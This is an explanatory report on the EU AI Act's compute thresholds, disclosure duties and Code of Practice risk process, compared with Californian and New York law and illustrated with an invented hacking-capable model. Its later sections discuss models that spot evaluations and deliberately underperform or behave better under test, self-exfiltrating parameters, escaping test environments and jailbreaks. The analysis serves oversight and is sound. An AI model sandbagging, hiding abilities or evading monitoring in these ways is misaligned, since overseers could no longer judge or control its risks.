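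A third of the example model's training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A company would have to train all 200 billion parameters on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach that. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

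A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold in the lower tier has to document only its own changes and new data. In the upper tier, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. When the Commission consulted on the draft in 2025, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger these duties, according to Pinsent Masons. The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the developer's own later versions belong to the same model's lifecycle, so the developer can't avoid its duties by calling an update a new model.

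The rule is generous to small firms, but it measures the effort put into a modification, which may not reflect how dangerous the result is. Someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the result may be much more dangerous than a version trained on trillions of extra tokens of French literature. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could perhaps treat such a modifier as a provider, but most modifiers will read the figure as a safe limit.

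### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties, and a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has more.

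New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 measured a company's size by its spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million, instead of by revenue. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also places its main duties on large frontier developers, apparently with the same thresholds as California's law.

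California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The European Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimated that training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. At the same price per operation, training one at California's threshold of 10^26 would cost hundreds of millions. The EU's upper tier can therefore include companies much smaller than the largest American laboratories.

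Unlike the EU's presumption, California's threshold is a definition, so a developer above 10^26 can't exempt itself by showing that its model is harmless, and officials can't add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. This makes the threshold easier to apply but much less flexible. Because of the revenue test, a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the duties for large developers. Lawmakers may accept this gap because such a company has few users, but its model could still do harm if it were stolen or escaped control.

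### What compute misses

According to recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, any threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Compute predicted these fairly well when developers improved their models mostly by making them bigger and training them on more data, but it predicts them less well now.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a 200-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that would add another 2 × 10^24. The total, 3.8 × 10^24, is still well under 10^25. The compute used to train the larger model appears not to count. New York's bill of June 2025 addressed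 this by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the compute for it cost more than $5 million.

A model's design also affects the calculation, because many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. In January 2025, R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the most capable models available, on mathematics and programming tests. Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards the total, but an operation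 used for it can add more capability than one used for initial training.

Neither threshold includes the compute a model uses after release. The example model performs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much compute as one with 1,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one fails, but this doesn't change the model's legal category.

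Critics of compute thresholds would rather test models directly. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's 2025 consultation filed in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric. It welcomes the AI Office's admission that compute is an "imperfect proxy", but accepts that relying on it for now could provide legal certainty. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, while an evaluation needs a model to test. A developer that wanted to stay in the lower tier also might not try very hard to bring out its model's abilities during an evaluation.

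Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to review, but a poor way to decide which ones the law should finally cover. The EU's system allows for this better than California's, because the Commission can exempt a large but weak model if its developer rebuts the presumption of risk, and can designate a small but dangerous one. Both powers depend on the Commission having the staff and the will to decide individual cases.

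### How many companies, and where the line should be

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would limit the upper tier to the 5 to 15 providers they had assumed. They warned, in their statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the Act passed, but hundreds might within a few years. Hundreds of models would not mean hundreds of providers, because one provider can release a dozen models. Still, that many models would be hard to reconcile with a tier meant for the most advanced ones.

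They asked the Commission to raise or update the threshold, set up a quick way to contest the presumption, explore measures other than compute, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too, so the demand did not come only from people who wanted less regulation.

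Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed reviewing the threshold regularly, with regulators and expert groups monitoring developments between reviews. In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. In July the Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25.

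The compute threshold is hard to adjust because technical progress gives reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Leading developers are training ever larger models, so 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the most advanced, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall. The Act's definition favours raising the threshold because it compares each model with the most advanced models of its time. The Commission has suggested that society may adapt to capabilities that were once alarming. This is plausible for convincing fake text but much less so for help with a pathogen, which doesn't become safer because a newer model gives better help.

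The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that updates details of a law without a full legislative process. The Act requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

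## What must a developer document and disclose under the EU AI Act, and who sees it?

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the summary. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice and offer a model with systemic risk must also write a safety framework and a Model Report. Most of this material goes to the AI Office or to business customers, and only the training summary has to be public in every case.

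Providers may use the Code to show that they comply with Article 53 until the EU has a harmonised standard (an official technical standard; providers that follow it are presumed to comply). A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

### Technical documentation

The technical documentation is the fullest of the four. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, it must cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the compute and energy used in training. The provider must also record the data's source and amount, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for bias and unsuitable sources. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk.

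For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the provider's evaluations and their results. Where applicable, it also covers adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together. The provider must have all this ready but only has to send it if the AI Office asks.

Downstream companies get a shorter list. The European Commission's *Annex XII* adds some things an engineer needs, such as the software the model works with and the maximum size of its inputs. It leaves out compute, energy, the amount of training data and the evaluation results. The last omission is odd, because Article 53 also requires the information to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. For example, a company building a medical chatbot would presumably want to know how often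 the model gets drug doses wrong.

The Code partly fills this gap. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a downstream company can ask for further information it needs to understand the model or meet its own duties under the Act. Signatories must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, but can still protect trade secrets.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories can meet both annexes' basic requirements with a single form. Each field in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has boxes showing whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. For example, information about the hardware and software needed to run the model is only for downstream companies, while information about energy use, the reasons for design choices and the methods for detecting illegal material in the data is only for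 regulators.

The form recommends short answers to many of its questions, such as 20 words on the architecture, 200 on why the provider made its main training choices and 400 on the training process. In 400 words, a provider can explain that a model first learned to predict the next word and then trained on human preferences, but a regulator can't judge from that whether the training was done carefully.

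Some fields report the same fact to different audiences with different precision. The model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of compute. The AI Office could get all three numbers to two significant figures. A national authority could get a range for the parameters (100 to 500 billion), one significant figure for the tokens (2 × 10^13) and only the order of magnitude for the compute (10^25). A company building on the model would get only the parameter range. The form requires no disclosure to the public, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documented information.

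The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk product built on another company's model. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, so the AI Office can still find out what the provider originally wrote if the model causes problems years later.

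Mätzler infers from the AI Office's first formal requests that the office expects providers to have this paperwork already. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

### The copyright policy

EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of content), unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what signatories promise to do. Their crawlers (programs that collect web pages) must not bypass paywalls, must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Signatories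 also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and provide a contact point for complaints.

A provider that does all this may still have infringed copyright, which is for the courts to decide. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish its copyright policy, and the Code only encourages it to publish a summary of that policy. A rightsholder who wants to know what a provider has copied therefore depends mainly on the summary of training content.

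### The public summary of training content

The summary is supposed to help people use rights they already have, such as copyright and data protection, and to help researchers study a model's limitations. Providers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), whether or not they have signed the Code. How much they disclose depends on where the data came from:

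- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one and a link to it, with a general description of the rest. "Large" means more than 3% of the public data of that type, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** whether the provider has commercial licences with rightsholders, and for what types of content.
- **Other private datasets:** the names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
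- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content.
- **User data:** whether the provider trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and information about other models used.

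The provider also describes how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. It doesn't have to reveal the proportions in which it mixed its sources, and it gives the total amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The example model, with 15 trillion tokens, would fall in the top band, "more than 10 trillion".

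A large provider that took content from a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them. A startup that did the same would have to list only 1,000, because small companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A national newspaper would probably find its website on the longer list, but a novelist with a small website probably wouldn't. Neither could tell from the summary whether a particular article or book was in the data. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a specific work.

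Campaigners had asked for much more detail. A blueprint by Open Future (2024) called for the total size of the training data and a list of every dataset. The Commission required less to protect trade secrets. It says that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders, as parties to the agreements, already know about them. This is convincing for a publisher that signed a licence, but an author may not know that her publisher licensed her book.

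Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, and they can leave gaps where the information no longer exists, as long as they explain the gaps.

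Few developers had published a public summary of their training content by January 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found four, from Hugging Face, Bria AI, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the Swiss AI Initiative, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and whether a reader could understand it. The Swiss summary scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's document scored lowest, with 33% and 25%.

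The Microsoft score is a little harsh, because Phi-4 came out in December 2024, its summary isn't due until August 2027, and Microsoft never called the document a summary under the Act. Still, Blankvoort and colleagues report that Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it obeys the laws on personal information, which would not answer the question in an official summary either.

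High scores also need some caution. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for a summary in which it reports training only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, and in most cases a reader still cannot compare the answers with the data.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the most revealing document for a model with systemic risk. Commitment 7 of the Code requires it, so a company that hasn't signed the Code must find another way to show that it meets Article 55. Signatories must give the report to the AI Office, without being asked, by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must first send an interim version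 that explains why the risks are acceptable.

In the earlier example of a model that helps an untrained person make a pathogen, the report would have to include the test result, how the company ran and scored the test, and, where applicable, how the model compared with people. It would also have to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office can then read what the model wrote and doesn't have to rely on the company's score. If five samples are too few, the Office can ask for more.

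The company then has to describe its safeguards and their limitations, justify its decision to go ahead, and say what conditions would invalidate that justification. The Code has separate rules for the risk assessment behind this justification. If outside experts evaluated the model, the company has to include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. If none did, it has to explain why the Code allowed it to proceed without an outside evaluation.

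The report also describes how the model is meant to behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). The company also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. If it has found a new way to improve capabilities or to train models much more efficiently, it may have to report that as well, because the discovery could change the risks from other models. This information would be very valuable to competitors.

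Signatories update the report when something seriously weakens their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or a large increase in the compute the model uses to answer. If they are changing the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they also send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Small companies can give less detail.

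Under Commitment 10, signatories keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, including the evaluation and testing information that Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, they also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to reduce risks. They don't have to publish summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means it is no riskier than a model whose risks were already acceptable.

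The company first decides what is "necessary". The maker of the pathogen-assisting model might publish a paragraph saying that tests found a danger and that it added safeguards, or it might conclude that publishing anything would not reduce the risk. California gives large developers less choice because it requires them to publish their safety frameworks.

### Who sees each document

The last three rows of this table apply only to signatories that have models with systemic risk.

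| Document | AI Office | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | Only the parts meant for them | Publication encouraged |
| Information for downstream companies | On request | Yes, and more on request | Publication encouraged |
| Copyright policy | On request | No duty to share | Summary encouraged |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
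| Safety framework | Yes, unredacted | No duty to share | Summary where necessary |
| Model Report | Yes, unredacted | No duty to share | Summary where necessary |
| Safety records | On request | No duty to share | No duty to share |

The only document that is always public covers training data and contains almost no information about whether a model is dangerous. The rules give Europeans no general right to know how a model did in tests for biological weapons or loss of control. Limiting public access was a deliberate choice, and there are good reasons for part of it.

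### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies keep two kinds of information from the public, for different reasons. Training methods and data sources are commercially valuable, and publishing them would give a company's research to its competitors. Publishing some safety information, such as which prompts made the model produce pathogen instructions or how the company guards the model's parameters, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

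The Act lets the regulator see the information, but the regulator must keep it confidential. *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute) requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. *Recital 167* (European Commission) gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Companies would be more reluctant to hand over unredacted Model Reports if anyone could read them.

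Confidentiality under Article 78 has limits. Authorities can still issue warnings, and the protection of trade secrets has exceptions taken from a 2016 EU directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A provider also can't refuse a valid request from the AI Office just because the answer contains a trade secret, since Article 53 expressly includes trade secrets in the information the Office may receive.

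Secrecy claims are harder to test when the information would go to a customer or the public. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies exaggerated trade-secret claims as an enforcement problem despite Article 78. If a provider tells a small software company that the model's error rates are confidential, the company can complain to the AI Office, but it has to dispute the claim without seeing the rates.

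One way to handle trade secret claims is to have an authority review the information and decide what to disclose. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the credit company argued that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that the credit company had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

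A similar procedure for training data would let a rightsholder challenge a particular omission without requiring the provider to publish the whole dataset. The Commission's template has no such procedure because the Commission weighed secrecy against disclosure once, for all providers, when it wrote the template. This is simpler for everyone, but Margoni and King see a risk that providers will disclose too little.

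### Whether outsiders can check

The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* objects that signatories don't have to publish their model documentation, and calls for public reporting. An independent biologist can't judge a company's pathogen test without knowing what the test was. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the regulator, because if the AI Office reads a weak Model Report and does nothing, the public may never learn that the report was weak.

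Defenders of the current arrangement can argue that the AI Office checks on the public's behalf, much as a medicines regulator reads drug companies' confidential files. This is a good argument for keeping dangerous details confidential, because the only alternative is to show them to everyone. But it depends on the Office having enough experts to understand what it receives, and it doesn't explain why so much harmless information is confidential by default. Disclosing the energy used in training would not help a terrorist, and a company could report that a model failed a safety test without publishing the questions. Many companies already publish this kind of information voluntarily, but they choose what to include.

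In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The public knows about this request because a Commission spokesperson described the questions, according to Uuk's summary of the press coverage. Article 78 protects any confidential information in the answers.

Even the AI Office mostly sees what the companies choose to write down, because an unredacted Model Report is the developer's own account of its tests. The open letter urged the EU to verify evaluation results as well as claims about compute.

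## What must a developer do about risk under the EU AI Act?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model (point a), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level (b), report serious incidents (c), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure (d). The evaluation must use standardised protocols, as MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* notes, and include adversarial testing. But the Article doesn't define an adequate test, set a level of acceptable risk or list the safeguards a provider needs.

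The Code of Practice supplies much of the detail for the companies that sign it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the duties into ten commitments, and the first six cover assessing and reducing risk. A developer writes a safety framework, identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

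In this invented example, a company is training a model called Kestrel, which is much better than the company's previous model at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The figures are also invented, but the steps come from the Code.

### Writing the safety framework

The framework must contain acceptance criteria, safeguards, forecasts and "trigger points", which set when the company runs quick tests during development. A company might test after each doubling of training compute, or before it gives more employees access. It must also state in the framework whether outside bodies, such as governments, influence its decision to release a model, but it does not have to give them any influence.

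The most important part of the framework is its risk tiers, which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be higher than any the model has reached. Kestrel's developer measures hacking ability with 20 simulated attacks. A model is in tier 2 if it can break into a poorly defended network with an expert's guidance. It is in tier 3 if it can break into a well-defended network without help in at least 10 of the 20 attempts. The previous model was in tier 2, and the developer forecasts in its framework that a model will reach tier 3 within a year.

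The company has also decided to release a tier 3 model only if safeguards keep the expected extra damage from cyberattacks below €10 million a year. The Code doesn't supply this figure or any other. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, likewise mixes example wording with blanks for the developer to fill in.

The Code sets these deadlines:

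| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least 2 weeks before release | Approve the framework |
| Within 5 business days of approval | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| At trigger points throughout the model's life | Run quick tests |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment |
| When something seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | Repeat the full assessment |
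| At least every 6 months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Repeat the full assessment |
| At least every 12 months after release | Check that the framework is adequate and that staff have followed it |

The first deadline can fall before training has started. If a company learns on 1 March that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies the Commission on 15 March, it needs an approved framework by 12 April.

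### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use these weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, which means enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure
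- harmful manipulation, which means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It keeps those that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

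The first of these conditions could exclude many risks. The Code lists discrimination among its examples, but much weaker models discriminate too, so a company could argue that its new model's bias is not a systemic risk. Other laws, including the Act's own rules for high-risk uses, may still cover the products in which that bias does harm.

Kestrel's new ability obviously affects the risk of cyber offence. It also affects the risk of loss of control, because a model that can break into other people's networks might break out of the company's isolated test environment. A developer that considered only cyber offence would miss this second risk.

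For each risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. The Code doesn't specify their number or length. In one scenario for Kestrel, criminal gangs use the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. In another, Kestrel copies its own parameters to a server outside the company.

### Testing the model

The Code requires companies to gather some evidence that isn't about the model itself, from sources such as research papers, incident databases and interviews with experts. Kestrel's developer needs to know how many gangs attack hospitals, how often they succeed and what an attack costs, and it can't learn any of that by testing Kestrel.

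The company then has to evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code sets three standards for these evaluations. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test, so the company should check, for instance, that the simulated attacks weren't in Kestrel's training data. External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. If the simulated hospital network has none of the old equipment that real hospitals use, Kestrel's score may be a poor guide to how it would perform against a real one. Reproducibility means that another team could get the same result. The company must also do some open-ended testing, since a fixed set of exercises only covers the dangers that its designers thought of.

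A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. In its ordinary form, Kestrel refuses many of the tasks and succeeds in 5 of the 20 attacks. After the team removes the refusals, gives the model better tools and lets it work for longer, it succeeds in 9. The second figure is the relevant one, because the Code requires testers to match what the attackers in the scenario could do. Testers must also match the products in which the company expects the model to be used. If they gave Kestrel no internet access, for example, they would learn little about a product that has it.

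Under the Code, testers also need relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They need enough time too, and the Code describes 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Finding out why a model failed a complicated exercise can take days, and sometimes the cause is a bug in the exercise, though 20 days could be a long wait for a company whose competitor is about to launch.

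These standards are demanding compared with what companies were doing when the Code appeared. In July 2025, CSET cited a report finding that fewer than half of the firms reviewed had described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company has to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Kestrel's developer uses numbers:

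extra damage = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × rise in success rate × damage per attack

It assumes that 50 gangs each attack four hospitals a year, which makes 200 attempts, and that each successful attack costs €5 million. It estimates that Kestrel's help would raise the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 10%. Without safeguards, that would mean 16 more successful attacks and €80 million of extra damage a year.

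The company must also allow a safety margin, both when it places the model in a tier and when it judges the safeguards. Kestrel succeeded in 9 of 20 attacks, one short of tier 3. But 20 attacks is a small sample, and Kestrel's true success rate could plausibly be from 26% to 66%. The company therefore treats any score of 7 or more as tier 3, so Kestrel must meet the €10 million limit.

The Code lists several reasons for a margin. The testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the assessment, and attackers may get around the safeguards. Kestrel's developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a filter that checks users' prompts. In tests, 10% of attackers' attempts got through. The company doubles that figure to allow for attackers who improve with practice.

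| Safeguards | Share of attempts that get through | Expected extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | €80 million |
| Refusals and filter, as measured | 10% | €8 million |
| Refusals and filter, with safety margin | 20% | €16 million |
| Refusals, filter and restricted access, with safety margin | 5% | €4 million |

The company could have released Kestrel on the measured figure alone, but the margin puts the risk over the limit, so it can't go ahead yet. Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The rule covers the company's own use of a model as well as its customers', which matters if staff start working with a powerful model months before its release.

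Kestrel's developer decides to offer the full hacking abilities only to security firms it has vetted. It then has to start again from the first step, and this time it finds a new scenario, in which a gang steals a security firm's login. It adds stricter identity checks and tests them, and the estimate falls to €4 million. The company can release Kestrel only if it also finds the other risks and the overall risk acceptable.

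A number like €4 million is less precise than it looks. If Kestrel raised the gangs' chance of success to 30% instead of 10%, the estimate would be €14 million and the model would fail. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions the decision depends on, so that a reader at the AI Office can dispute them.

### Safeguards and security

The Code lets the company choose its safeguards, but they must hold up against people who try to defeat them. Attackers may use jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) or train the model to stop refusing. The safeguards must also suit how the company releases the model. Kestrel's filter and vetting only work while the company runs the model on its own servers. If the company published the parameters, users could run the model without either safeguard, so the company would have to find the risks acceptable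 without them.

To protect the model from theft, the company must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code counts AI models as insiders too, because a model might try to copy its own parameters or sabotage the company's work.

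An appendix lists the security measures. For unreleased parameters, for example, a company must keep a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypt the copies, and review at least every six months who has access. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The security duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. However, a less capable model could still be better at one dangerous task.

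Once Kestrel is on the market, the company must monitor it and give outside evaluators access. The annual check of the framework must also record any time the company departed from its own rules, and why. If a departure might happen again, the company must make a plan to correct the problem.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

CSET points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and that other people may be less tolerant. In Kestrel's case, the company could have released the model with no safeguards, even with a generous margin for error, if it had set its limit at €200 million instead of €10 million. The hospitals would have paid for the damage with no say in the limit.

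Defenders of the Code can reply that it limits a company's choice of criteria. The company must justify in writing why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office reads the justification. The framework must also be state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that providers already accept among themselves, so a company can't defend a lax rule by showing that its competitors have the same one. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could tell Kestrel's developer that a limit of €200 million doesn't satisfy Article 55, even if the developer's framework sets that limit.

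The criteria may also be revised. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text of the chapter, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments in frontier AI, which would make it hard for the Office to know when a company's criteria had become outdated.

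This reply is convincing about methods, because research can show that 20 simulated attacks are too few or that a filter is easy to evade. It is much less convincing about how much risk is acceptable, because research cannot establish how many ransomware attacks on hospitals a society should accept in return for a better coding assistant. That is a political judgement that neither the Act nor the Code makes. The company makes it first, and the AI Office can challenge the company's judgement only if it is prepared to defend a different one.

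An earlier draft of the Code required tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would at least have let the Office compare companies. The drafters removed this requirement because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways, so one company's tier 3 may now be another's tier 2.

### When a model recognises a test

All these steps rely on the model behaving in tests much as it will in use. But models can often detect a test, as the California report warned. The Commission raised the related problem of monitoring new models in its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026.

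A model that recognises a test could mislead its developer by doing worse than it can, which would hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the testers read Kestrel's written reasoning and find that in 6 of its 11 failed attacks it remarked that the network looked artificial. If it failed those 6 on purpose, it could have scored 15 instead of 9. Developers can make the network more realistic, or train the model further on similar tasks to bring out abilities it isn't showing.

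A model might also behave better in a test than it would elsewhere, which is harder to deal with. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is at most about 3 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). But if the model suspected a test in 900 of those runs, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. Over a million real tasks, that raises the limit from about 3,000 cases of misbehaviour to about 30,000. Even the higher limit may be too low, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

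The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, and signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of this. They must also treat a model's ability to detect evaluations as a possible source of systemic risk. New findings that seriously undermine the external validity of a company's tests are grounds for a new assessment, even if the model hasn't changed.

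A developer can't use a model's awareness of being tested as an excuse, because it may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A good result from a test the model recognised is weak support for that decision. The developer should widen its safety margin and rely more on safeguards that don't need the model's cooperation, such as isolating the model from other systems, limiting what it can do without approval and monitoring it in real use. For loss of control, where the risk depends on how a model behaves when it detects no oversight, these safeguards may be stronger evidence of acceptable risk than any test score.

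The Code doesn't specify what share of test runs a model can recognise as tests before the results become worthless, and it doesn't expressly require companies to report that share. The AI Office could ask companies for this figure, and probably should, because a test that finds no problems means little without it.

Companies also can't simply train away the suspicion or the misbehaviour. Samwald and colleagues mention, as an example of a safeguard's limitations, that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. A developer that trains its model until it passes its tests may therefore have made it safer, or only better at passing them.

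### How the Code changed during drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved about 1,000 participants. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 responses to the first consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. The third draft appeared in March 2025. The final version was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July.

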